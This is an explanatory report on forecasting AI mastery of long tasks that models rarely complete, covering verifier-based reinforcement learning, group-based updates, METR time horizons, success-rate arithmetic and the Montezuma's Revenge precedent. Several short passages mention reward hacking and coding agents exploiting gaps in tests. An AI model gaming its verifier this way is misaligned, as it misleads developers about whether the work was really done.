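# Forecasting when AI will master long tasks that it almost never completes

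## Training against a verifier, and why rare success is a problem for it

Training against a verifier is a form of reinforcement learning. An AI model attempts tasks, an automatic procedure called the verifier scores each result, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The verifier may be a suite of software tests, a program that checks mathematical proofs, or a measurement such as how fast a piece of code runs. Researchers usually call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Much of AI's recent progress in programming and mathematics comes from it, because in both fields a computer can check the answer.

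Training against a verifier reinforces a model's successful attempts. Some long tasks have a reliable verifier that models almost never pass, so nearly every attempt scores zero and the algorithm has almost nothing to reinforce. Reinforcement learning had this problem in the 2010s with video games such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which random play almost never reaches the first reward. A forecast of when AI will master such a task therefore needs to consider how well a computer can check the result and how often current models succeed.

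### The training loop

In each round of the loop, the model attempts a task, the verifier scores the attempt, and training updates the model. This works on questions with a short answer, but long tasks are mostly agentic, which means that the model acts step by step in an environment that responds to it. AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday chores in digital applications, is typical. The model writes Python code, runs it, reads the output, and repeats this for dozens of turns. Hidden tests then check the state of the applications. An attempt is one full run of this process, from the start to the score.

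*Explorer-Zero* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, sets out the quantity that training tries to raise:

*J*(θ) = average of *R*(*x*, τ) over tasks *x* and attempts τ

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, τ is the record of everything the model did and saw during an attempt, and *R* is 1 if the verifier accepts the finished attempt and 0 otherwise.

For the update, many laboratories use a method that compares attempts at the same task with one another. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, describe it step by step. The model attempts one task *n* times, and the algorithm gives attempt *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, the weight

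*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the *n* rewards) / (standard deviation of the *n* rewards)

Attempts with a positive weight become more likely and attempts with a negative weight less likely. Suppose two attempts out of eight pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every weight is zero, and the model learns nothing from the eight attempts, however long they took. This is common early in training, according to *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026). Other algorithms replace the group average with a critic, a second network that learns to predict the score. But a critic trained only on zeros soon predicts zero, so the weights are again about zero.

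In the examples so far, the model earns an outcome reward, which *F-GRPO* (2026) defines as one that depends only on whether the final result is correct. An agent with ten bugs to fix earns 1 for fixing all ten and 0 for fixing nine. An outcome reward is sparse when almost all attempts fail to earn it. The reward for fixing all ten bugs might be sparse for one model and easy for its successor to earn, so sparsity depends on both the task and the model and can disappear as models improve.

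Rare success was a problem when researchers at Tencent trained T1, a model that works in a Linux terminal. T1 can take more than 300 turns on a single task, although its average rose only from about 10 to about 21 during training. Many of the training tasks were too hard for the model to finish, and Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) write in *T1* that complete successes were "too rare to provide a useful learning signal". Their first run with a pass-or-fail reward raised the share of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of terminal work, from 43.8% to 47.2%. It never reached the 49.4% scored by a version of the model trained only to imitate selected attempts. A later run that also rewarded partial success reached 64.0%. This suggests that rewarding partial success helped, but the team had also switched to a better starting model and a different set of training tasks by then, so the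 change in reward may not explain the whole gain.

### Time horizon

Forecasts about long tasks mostly use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, that a model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and times the ones who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. This figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the model usually works several times faster than the human experts. A long task must also be one that can't simply be divided among many people, so a thousand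 separate one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed the measure partly as a forecasting tool. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The week is approximate because most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates.

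The time horizon is a poor guide to a particular task that models almost never complete. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third, failed on every run for about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a two-hour horizon can therefore never complete a particular two-hour task. Six runs are also too few to distinguish a task that the model would complete once in fifty attempts from one that it would complete once in a million, and that difference matters enormously for training.

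Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for these systems hardly rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length.

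### The verifier's law

The best-known argument from checkability to a forecast is from 2025. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, started from the observation that many problems, such as a sudoku, take much longer to solve than to check. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability into five conditions:

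- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Fast checking: a check takes a few seconds.
- Checking at scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- Low noise: the score tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

A task can meet the first four conditions and fail the last. One kind of job that T1 trained on is to find which of hundreds of changes to a program introduced a fault, repair the fault, rebuild the program and show that the repair works. Everyone can agree that the job is done when a good set of tests passes. The tests run quickly, a thousand copies can run at once, and if they are thorough, a pass means that the job is finished. But suppose that a model completes the job once in 100,000 attempts and that only a full pass earns any reward.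 In a batch of 500 attempts, every attempt will almost certainly score zero, and one that found the fault but failed to rebuild the program will score the same as one that made no progress.

Wei's own example of a task that meets all five conditions is the very different problem of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and tests candidate solutions, has worked on it. Any valid packing has a size, so even a poor one gives the search something to improve on.

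Wei concedes that most benchmarks fail the fifth condition, but replies that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples yields a continuous score. A model's score on a whole benchmark can indeed rise gradually, for example from 40% to 45%. But averaging doesn't help with a single task on which every result is zero, because the average is also zero. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, who developed a training method that mixes the two kinds of score, similarly argue that pass-or-fail checkers are reliable but that their all-or-nothing reward limits what a model can learn.

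Wei's general law gives no date. The forecast that AI will solve such problems "in the next few years" covers only solvable problems that meet all five conditions. Someone who predicts that AI will soon master a task merely because the task has a good test suite ignores the condition that matters most for long tasks.

### Three obstacles that look alike on a chart

A low score on a long task can have quite different causes, and forecasts often run them together.

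Sometimes no reliable check exists. Nobody can write a test that separates a moving eulogy from a merely competent one. The same is true of much of research, such as choosing which question to work on next. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of the designs useful, though the newest models came much closer than those of a year before. A check can also be wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, gives the example of an agent that earns reward for retrieving an outdated fact because the verifier compares its answer with an old stored copy of the web. And a check that works for one model may fail with the next. *The Verification Horizon*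 argues that developers of coding agents have to keep rebuilding their tests because stronger models find new gaps to exploit.

In other cases the check is excellent, but almost no attempt passes it. A beginner who turns a scrambled Rubik's cube at random, and is told only "solved" or "not solved", will get a correct verdict every time but learn nothing from it. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2026) analyses this situation mathematically for reasoning models. It uses the ratio of the amount of text a model may produce in one attempt to the amount it would need, on average, to reach its first correct solution. As this ratio falls towards zero, informative attempts become rare and the number of samples needed for training rises steeply.

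However, whether success is too rare to train on depends on how many attempts the budget allows. Pu and colleagues argue that other teams gave up on hard tasks too soon. If a model completes a task once in twenty attempts, going from 8 attempts per update to 32 raises the chance of seeing both a pass and a failure from 34% to 81%. Using large groups of attempts and a plain pass-or-fail reward, among other changes, they brought a small open model to the top of the AppWorld leaderboard in February 2026. This is good evidence that a success rate of one in twenty is workable, but little evidence about one in a million, where the same remedy would need millions of attempts per update.

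Some tasks have a reliable check and a fair number of successes, but every attempt is slow or expensive. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which is easy to propose but takes years to test for whether it is good for people. AI training has milder versions of this problem. One batch of attempts for T1 used hundreds of hours of computer time before the model changed at all. Rare success is a bigger problem when attempts are slow or expensive, because many of them fail before one succeeds.

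*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the projected task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times what Google observed. Naam attributes this to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks that a machine can score, while real work is messy. If that is right, the gap is mostly due to missing checks and is little evidence about tasks that have a good check but almost no successes.

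### The claim, and the objection from transfer

The claim to test is that forecasts based on verifiability alone predict mastery too early for tasks that have a good verifier but almost no successes. Such forecasts assume that training can start as soon as a verifier exists, but training on the task itself can start only once a model sometimes passes.

Past forecasts give the claim some support, but not much. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) looked back at arguments for very fast progress that year on easily verified programming tasks. Greenblatt had found these arguments reasonably compelling, and they might have implied a time horizon of eight hours by that month, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two. Progress had been faster than in 2024, with the time horizon doubling in about 135 days rather than 185, but there was no great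 jump.

Within months, Cotra made the opposite mistake. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 prediction that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Weeks after that prediction, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about 5 for the previous leader, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate had a wide margin of error, from 5.3 to 66 hours. Taken at face value, it means that models passed the eight-hour mark only about half a year after the date Greenblatt had considered. Both forecasts concern tasks that a model completes about half the time, so neither directly tests what happens when the success rate is close to zero.

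The strongest objection to the claim is that a model can train on shorter tasks, where it succeeds often, and carry the skill over to the long one. If this transfer is strong enough, the success rate on the long task will rise despite the lack of reward there. *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) aims to build long-horizon reasoning through reinforcement learning, using only existing short problems as raw material. T1 offers a test with agents. Its average score on Long-Horizon Terminal Bench, a set of 46 hard tasks, rose from 18.9 to 27.9 over the whole course of training, although none of its training tasks came from that benchmark.

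That result is weaker than it looks because this benchmark awards partial credit, so a model can raise its average by getting further into the tasks without finishing more of them. Performance on shorter tasks also poorly predicted the ranking on longer ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored below T1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (51.5% against 64.0%) but above it on the long tasks (37.3 against 27.9).

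How much training on short tasks helps with a long one probably depends on what the long task requires. If it is a chain of familiar stages, better training on each stage will raise the success rate on the whole task, and once the model sometimes succeeds, it can be trained on the long task directly. But if the task also requires a skill that short tasks never exercise, such as noticing on the third day that a decision made on the first was a mistake, the success rate could stay near zero for much longer despite practice on short tasks.

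## Estimating how often attempts succeed and what a success costs

A forecast for a particular long task should start from its success rate, *p*, the share of a given model's attempts that pass the verifier. From *p* a forecaster can work out how many attempts a success takes, what it costs, and how often a batch of attempts changes the model at all. These calculations are simple, but *p* is hard to measure when it is very small.

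### When a group of attempts is usable

The group-based update rule from the previous section is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). A group of *G* attempts at a task is usable only if it contains both a success and a failure. If attempts succeed independently of one another, all *G* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴳ and all succeed with probability *p*ᴳ. The chance of a usable group is therefore

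1 − (1 − *p*)ᴳ − *p*ᴳ

On a hard task the last term is negligible, and the chance is roughly *G* × *p* as long as that product is small. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, about 1.6% of its groups of 16 will be usable.

By the same formula, the group size *G* must be at least about ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*) for a fraction *c* of groups to be usable. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, for example, half of all groups will be usable when each contains about 690 attempts. Pu and colleagues recommend estimating *p* for the hardest tasks in a pilot run and using it to choose the group size.

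Usable groups on hard tasks also give a noisy signal. When only one attempt in a group of *G* succeeds, it gets a weight of √(*G* − 1) and each failure gets −1/√(*G* − 1). In a group of 16, the weights are +3.9 and −0.26, so the one success determines most of the update. If that attempt included some useless steps and a lucky one, training reinforces all of them.

GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, but this isn't true of every algorithm. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored each failure −1 and did not subtract the group average, so training on a group of failures still made those failed attempts less likely. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on maths problems for which all eight attempts had failed. On two difficult benchmarks, the trained model solved a larger share of problems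 at least once in 256 attempts than the starting model did.

This exception is real but probably limited. Making common mistakes less likely makes everything else the model might write more likely. That helps if a correct solution is among the likelier alternatives, as it may well be on a maths problem that the model has failed only eight times. On a task with thousands of steps, most of the alternatives to a failed attempt would also fail.

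### Measuring a small success rate

On average, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts, but the number varies a lot. After 1/*p* attempts there is still a 37% chance of having seen no success, and it takes about 3/*p* attempts to be 95% sure of seeing one.

The same arithmetic limits what a run of failures can show. If a model fails *n* times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that *p* is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to mathematical problems that a model failed 128 times, which puts the upper limit at 2.3%. The model might therefore solve such a problem as often as once in 43 attempts. The rule is only rough for very small samples. If all six of METR's runs on a task fail, the exact upper limit is 39%.

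A practical way to measure *p* is to sample in rounds and stop when the answer is clear. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave a model up to 256 attempts at each maths problem, repeated this with three random seeds, and averaged the position of the first correct answer. They then sorted the problems into five levels:

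- Easy: the first attempt is correct.
- Medium: the first success comes between attempts 2 and 8.
- Hard: between attempts 9 and 32.
- Frontier: between attempts 33 and 256.
- Beyond: no success in 256 attempts.

The levels are specific to one model, so researchers have to measure them again after training or when a new model comes out. "Beyond" includes both problems with a success rate of half a percent, which a larger group would make trainable, and problems the model would not solve in a billion attempts.

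When a model scores zero, a forecaster should first check that nothing other than the model's ability caused it. Pu and colleagues found that faults in the environment were silently corrupting attempts at AppWorld, a benchmark of chores in digital applications. Training runs stalled at a score of about 47% before they stabilised the server that ran the applications, while otherwise similar runs with comparable methods reached 73–74% afterwards. Limits on turns and text can also lower scores. Their untrained model completed 22.8% of the standard test tasks when it had 50 turns, and 32.4% when it had 100 turns and room for more text. Before METR publishes a result, its staff check for broken tasks, models that reached their text limit, and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the task was meant to require.

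### A worked example with twenty stages

Suppose that a task has 20 stages, that each depends on the one before, and that only the final result earns a reward. Suppose also that the model gets each stage right 60% of the time, given that all earlier stages are right. This is its stage reliability. The success rate for the whole task is

*p* = 0.6²⁰ ≈ 0.000037, or 0.0037%

One success then takes about 27,000 attempts on average. If an attempt costs $50 in computing, a success costs about $1.4 million. The table compares this with shorter tasks, assuming the same stage reliability and, for simplicity, the same cost per attempt.

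| Stages | Success rate | Attempts per success | Cost per success | Usable groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 13 | $640 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 165 | $8,300 | 9% |
| 20 | 0.0037% | 27,000 | $1.4 million | 0.06% |

With 10 stages, a group of 16 attempts contains a success 9% of the time. That is inefficient, but a team with many such tasks would still get some signal from every round of training. With 20 stages, only about one group in 1,700 contains a success, and the update from that group would depend on a single successful attempt.

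The same multiplication makes *p* very sensitive to stage reliability, which tends to rise from one model to the next. At 70% reliability per stage, the 20-stage task would take about 1,250 attempts per success instead of 27,000.

Measuring such a small *p* directly would cost even more than finding a success. By the rule of three, it takes about 82,000 failures in a row, or $4.1 million, to show that a model succeeds less than once in 27,000 attempts. Testing the stages separately is far cheaper, if the state of the task can be saved and restored. Fifty tries at each of the 20 stages, at a twentieth of the full cost per try, would cost $2,500 and would usually estimate *p* to within a factor of about three. Each try has to start from a correct result of the earlier stages. Ideally the model produced that result itself, because an expert's tidier version may make the next stage easier than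 it would be in a real attempt.

Wang and colleagues tested whether success falls off in this way. They invented algebra puzzles in which every operation has a definite answer, such as combining moves of a Rubik's cube, and measured how often models got single operations right and how often they solved chains of two to five. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the chain. After training, the product of the single-step success rates also predicted success on the whole chain well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Before training, some Llama and Gemma models did poorly on nearly all chains, so the relationship was hard to see in those models. Chains of five operations are also very short compared with the tasks this report is about.

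### Corrections for real tasks

In the example, every stage has the same reliability and every attempt has the same odds of success. Real data are much more uneven, so an average can be badly misleading.

GPT-5's success rate varied widely across tasks near its time horizon. METR found that it always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. Suppose its average success rate on these tasks was 50%. If it had succeeded half the time on every task, practically every group of 16 attempts would be usable. But tasks on which it always succeeds or always fails give no usable groups, so the share of groups that are usable could be as low as a third.

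An average success rate near zero can hide large differences between tasks. If a model completes 0.6% of attempts across 100 long tasks, it might succeed 0.6% of the time on each, or it might complete one task 60% of the time and never complete the other 99. In the second case, the model would quickly master the one task in training and learn nothing directly from the rest. A forecaster therefore needs the success rate on each task, but benchmark reports often give only the average.

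For a given average reliability, the success rate is also lower when some stages are less reliable than others. The worked example treats all 20 stages as equally reliable, so it is optimistic in this respect. If ten stages have a reliability of 90% and ten have 30%, the average is still 60%, but *p* falls to about one in 490,000. If 19 stages have a reliability of 63% and the model can't do the last one at all, the average is still about 60%, but *p* is zero.

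It is pessimistic in another respect, because it allows no second chances. A programmer who breaks something at stage 4 can notice at stage 5 and go back to fix it. If the model detected every failed stage and could retry it once with the same odds, its stage reliability would rise from 60% to 84%, and *p* would rise from 0.0037% to 3%. One success would then take 33 attempts on average. A model's ability to detect and repair its mistakes may therefore matter more than how often it makes them.

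This ability does seem to improve with training. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, trained a model on AppWorld with a method called LOOP. By the end, the model gave up about a third as often as before when a call to an application failed. But a model can only recover from mistakes it can detect, so a wrong assumption that produces no error message until the final test is much harder to repair.

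### Whether training can find solutions the model never samples

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to do a task that it never completes in a thousand attempts. This matters for forecasts because, if training only makes a model's existing solutions more frequent, progress on tasks with no successes will require a better starting model or outside help.

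Both sides mostly use pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. Pass@256 roughly measures what the model could solve at all, given many attempts and a verifier.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the starting models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its trained version. In another run, training raised the average success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts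 (pass@256) fell.

A model given many attempts at a maths problem may reach the right number by luck, despite bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve. On a benchmark of school maths, the starting model had solved 25 such problems, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of them. The same pattern appeared on programming problems, where a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. They concluded that training had made the models better at producing solutions they could already produce, but that the models had lost some rare solutions.

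Theoretical work supports the same conclusion. *On the Limits of RLVR* offers a proof that this kind of training mostly stays within the solutions that the starting model can already produce. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports a result by Davis and Recht that no algorithm of this family can make progress if the starting model can't generate any correct answers. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so this condition hardly ever holds literally. Yue and colleagues themselves note that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. In practice, the limit is therefore how many attempts someone can afford.

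Several groups have since found problems that models never solved at first but later could. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that longer training can enable a model to solve some problems that it initially fails even with extensive sampling.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues offered an explanation for why Yue and colleagues saw no such gain overall. They followed the maths problems that a starting model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable early in ordinary training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the total fell. They attributed this to further training on problems the model could already solve. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of practically 100%, so more training on it can't raise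 pass@256 but does make the model's answers less varied. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, the average success rate on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Part of the decline in Yue and colleagues' results may therefore come from training too long on problems that were already solved. But 256 failed attempts are weak evidence that a model could not solve a problem, since they are consistent with a success rate of up to 1.2%.

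Wang and colleagues showed that a model can learn a solution without ever being rewarded for it. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on longer chains of operations. Of the chains that a model had failed 128 times before training, 22.6% became reliably solvable, which the team defined as a success rate of at least 12.5%. The average success rate on these was about 60%. The multiplication rule explains why. If each step in a five-step chain succeeds 30% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 0.24% of the time, so 128 attempts usually produce no successes. If each step's success rate rises to 70%, the chain succeeds 17% of the time.

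The most controlled evidence comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language in which a few rules replace groups of letters with a single letter. The model had to reduce a long word to one target letter and was rewarded only for reaching the target in the right format. For the harder words, a solution that applied one rule at a time wouldn't fit within the model's output limit. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 16 test words at either of the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts per word. Afterward, it solved many words at those levels within 16 attempts.

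Since the researchers knew every rule of the language, they could see what had changed. The model first became more reliable at single rules. Later it began to combine several rules into one valid shortcut. No such shortcut had appeared among the rules it learned from at the start, so training did more than make an existing solution more frequent. These shortcuts overtook single rules after about 12,500 rounds of training. But 60% of the training words were easy enough to solve one rule at a time, so the model had plenty of successes to learn from while it developed the shortcuts.

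Two results show how much depends on the starting model. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which training succeeds if the starting model chooses the correct step often enough. Otherwise, training produces a worse method that sometimes reaches the right answer by accident. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and Li, 2026) found that most of the benefit of training can come from very few choices. In its experiment, a starting model wrote its own solutions, but the trained model's top choice of word replaced its own wherever the two differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the improvement in first-attempt success. With 256 attempts, the combined models solved 67.5% of problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone.

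Cai and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary training alone does not extend the range of problems a model can solve. Across five small models, it lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. When they added a few worked solutions from a stronger model for problems at or beyond the limit of what the models could solve, and then continued with reinforcement learning, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models.

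These studies make the strict version of the limit hard to defend. Reinforcement learning can make a model solve problems that it had failed hundreds or even a thousand times. In the clearest cases, though, the model already had the necessary steps and could earn rewards on easier problems that used them. None of these experiments shows that training on final results alone can teach a model a step it could not perform at all. They also used small models and mostly problems that a model answers in a single response. Yue and colleagues suggested that training over many turns in an environment might give a different result.

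### Long tasks on which some attempts succeed

Training over many turns has worked well when success was uncommon but not extremely rare. The best-documented case is CANOPY, which Pu and colleagues used to train an open 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld.

LOOP, the earlier method, made six attempts per task, rewarded each attempt for the share of tests it passed, and left out the hardest of three difficulty levels. CANOPY made 32 attempts per task, rewarded only attempts that passed every test, and kept the hardest tasks. It trained on just 90 tasks. In each of 90 rounds, the model attempted all of them, and the algorithm made one update from the 2,880 results. A small penalty limited how far the model drifted from its starting point, so that its attempts stayed varied.

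The average success rate on the standard test tasks rose from 22.8% to 79.5% with the same limits on turns and text, and reached 83.2% with more turns and text at test time. During training, groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about ten rounds. This suggests that practice on the easier tasks raised the success rate on the hardest ones until some attempts at those also succeeded and the model could learn from them.

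Pu and colleagues then changed one setting at a time and trained again:

- With 8 attempts per task instead of 32, the score fell by 16.4 points.
- Without the hardest tasks, it fell by 6.0 points.
- With a reward for the share of tests passed, it fell by 1.8 points.

The last result suggests that partial credit added nothing once there were enough attempts. The first result is harder to interpret, because the run with 8 attempts per task also had only a quarter as many attempts in total. More rounds of training might have closed some of the gap. Each setting also had only one training run, so the difference of 1.8 points could be chance.

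A version of the method also worked on software repair. The model tried to fix real programs, and its repairs were scored by running each program's own tests. Training on 5,639 tasks raised the share of problems it solved on SWE-bench Verified, a standard software repair benchmark, from 31.3% to 47.9%. No training task came from a program that appears in the benchmark. Attempts that crashed or produced no usable change scored −0.2, slightly worse than a wrong repair, so the reward was not purely pass or fail.

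Pu and colleagues see their results as evidence against Yue and colleagues' limit, because the trained AppWorld model completed 86.9% of the tasks in one attempt while the starting model completed only 58.9% in four. But four attempts are far too few to show what a model can't do, since Yue and colleagues' starting models often needed tens or hundreds to catch up with the trained ones.

CANOPY also depended on cheap attempts. The main run used 259,200 attempts and about 2,690 hours of GPU time, or 37 GPU-seconds per attempt. At $50 per attempt, the same run would cost $13 million. The starting model also already completed more than a fifth of the test tasks. If every training task had that success rate, only about one in 4,000 groups of 32 attempts would contain no successes. For the 20-stage task, with a success rate of 0.0037%, 259,200 attempts would yield nine or ten successes.

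Another approach is to make the attempts more different from one another. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026), a team at Apple had the model write a short plan before each action, and sampled the plans more randomly than the actions. The team reasoned that random actions often differ only trivially, such as tapping the same button in a slightly different place, whereas different plans lead to different results. In a quarter of attempts, the team also showed the model a plan that had failed earlier and told it to criticise that plan and try something else.

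On 606 hard programming problems, the starting model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. The best ordinary method raised the success rate on a single attempt to 64%, and strategy-guided exploration raised it to 73%. This is stronger evidence than CANOPY's that a method can go beyond what the starting model can sample, because 2,048 failures on a problem imply a success rate below about 0.15%. However, the gain over the starting model's 69% was only a few percentage points, and the model could often read the error messages from failed programs, which contain more information than a score of zero.

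Szot and colleagues got a similar result in a simulated household, but not on AppWorld or a benchmark of phone tasks. On those two, the trained model solved fewer tasks in a single attempt than the starting model could solve in many, although it solved more than the starting model when both had many attempts. The method also depended on the model's ability to plan. On especially hard programming problems, it helped models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but a model with 600 million still solved almost none.

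Both methods show that a reward for the final result can be enough for training when some attempts succeed. Making more attempts, or choosing them better, extends this to more tasks. Neither team trained on a task with a success rate as low as in the 20-stage example, where a success would still cost $140,000 after a tenfold improvement.

### Six questions about a task

The following questions help decide whether rare success will delay training on a task. If the answer to the first is "no", the task needs a verifier before anything else. For each of the others, a "yes" makes a long delay more likely, and a "no" suggests a way around the problem.

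1. Is success checkable? The verifier should accept correct results and reject wrong ones, including results from a model that is trying to exploit its gaps.

2. Is success checkable only at the end? In the 20-stage example, a check after each stage would let failed attempts stop after 2.5 stages on average. That would cut the cost of a success from $1.4 million to about $170,000, even if the model learned nothing from the checks.

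3. Is the current success rate near zero? The answer should come from results for this task, with enough attempts and generous limits on time and text. "Near zero" depends on the price of an attempt: one success in 1,000 is affordable at 10 cents per attempt but not at $10,000.

4. Does nothing earlier predict success? Look for a measurement partway through, such as the number of tests passed, that is higher in attempts that eventually succeed. If the model has no successes to compare, those of a stronger model or a human expert can serve instead.

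5. Are attempts expensive, or impossible to restart midway? If the 20-stage task could be saved after stage 10 and resumed from there, each half would take about 165 tries. Some 330 half-length tries would then replace 27,000 full attempts. A software project can usually be copied and resumed in this way, but a living cell culture can't.

6. Is the skill absent from shorter tasks on which a model can train? If not, transfer from those tasks may be enough to raise the success rate. The best test is to train a model on the shorter tasks and measure whether it gets further in the long one.

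## How the hard-exploration games were solved, and how long it took

In the 2010s, researchers tested reinforcement learning mainly on Atari 2600 video games, a few of which presented the problem of rare success with few other complications. The score reliably measures success, an attempt takes very few resources, and a computer can run a thousand copies at once. Even so, the first program to match people on all 57 games in the standard set came five years after the first well-known program to match them on many Atari games.

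### Why the deep Q-network scored zero

DeepMind published that first program, the deep Q-network (DQN), in *Nature* in February 2015. DQN takes in the screen and predicts how many points will follow each possible action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction and occasionally a random one. When it earns points, training raises the predictions for the actions that led to them, so DQN takes those actions more often.

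This works if random play earns points fairly often, as it does in most Atari games. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) lists average random-play scores of 148 in Space Invaders and 0.0 in Montezuma's Revenge. Without points, DQN's predictions for all actions stay close to zero, so its choices remain little better than random.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through rooms full of traps. The first reward is 100 points for a key in the first room. To get it, the explorer has to:

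1. climb down a ladder
2. get down a rope
3. climb down a second ladder
4. jump over a moving skull
5. climb up a third ladder and jump to the key.

In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) calculate the chance of getting the key by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage, as in the 20-stage example. If random play got through each of the five stages one time in ten, it would get the key once in 100,000 attempts. In practice, random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps.

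*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) reports that DQN scored 0 on the game. The best previous system, a large-scale version of DQN called Gorila, averaged 4.16 points, equivalent to picking up the key in one game out of 24. The usual human baseline is 4,753 points.

Accounts differ on whether DQN ever reached a reward. *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes the failure to DQN never reaching one. But Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that even a random player finds the key every few hundred thousand steps, so exploration may not have been the only problem. DQN trained on 200 million frames, or about 50 million actions if each action lasts four frames. A random player would find the key about a hundred times in that many actions.

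By 2018, general-purpose algorithms with no special exploration method reliably averaged about 2,500 points. Part of the early difficulty was therefore that DQN learned too little from the few successes available to it. A newer training method may be able to learn from a success rate that was too low for an older one.

### Subgoals and rewards for novelty

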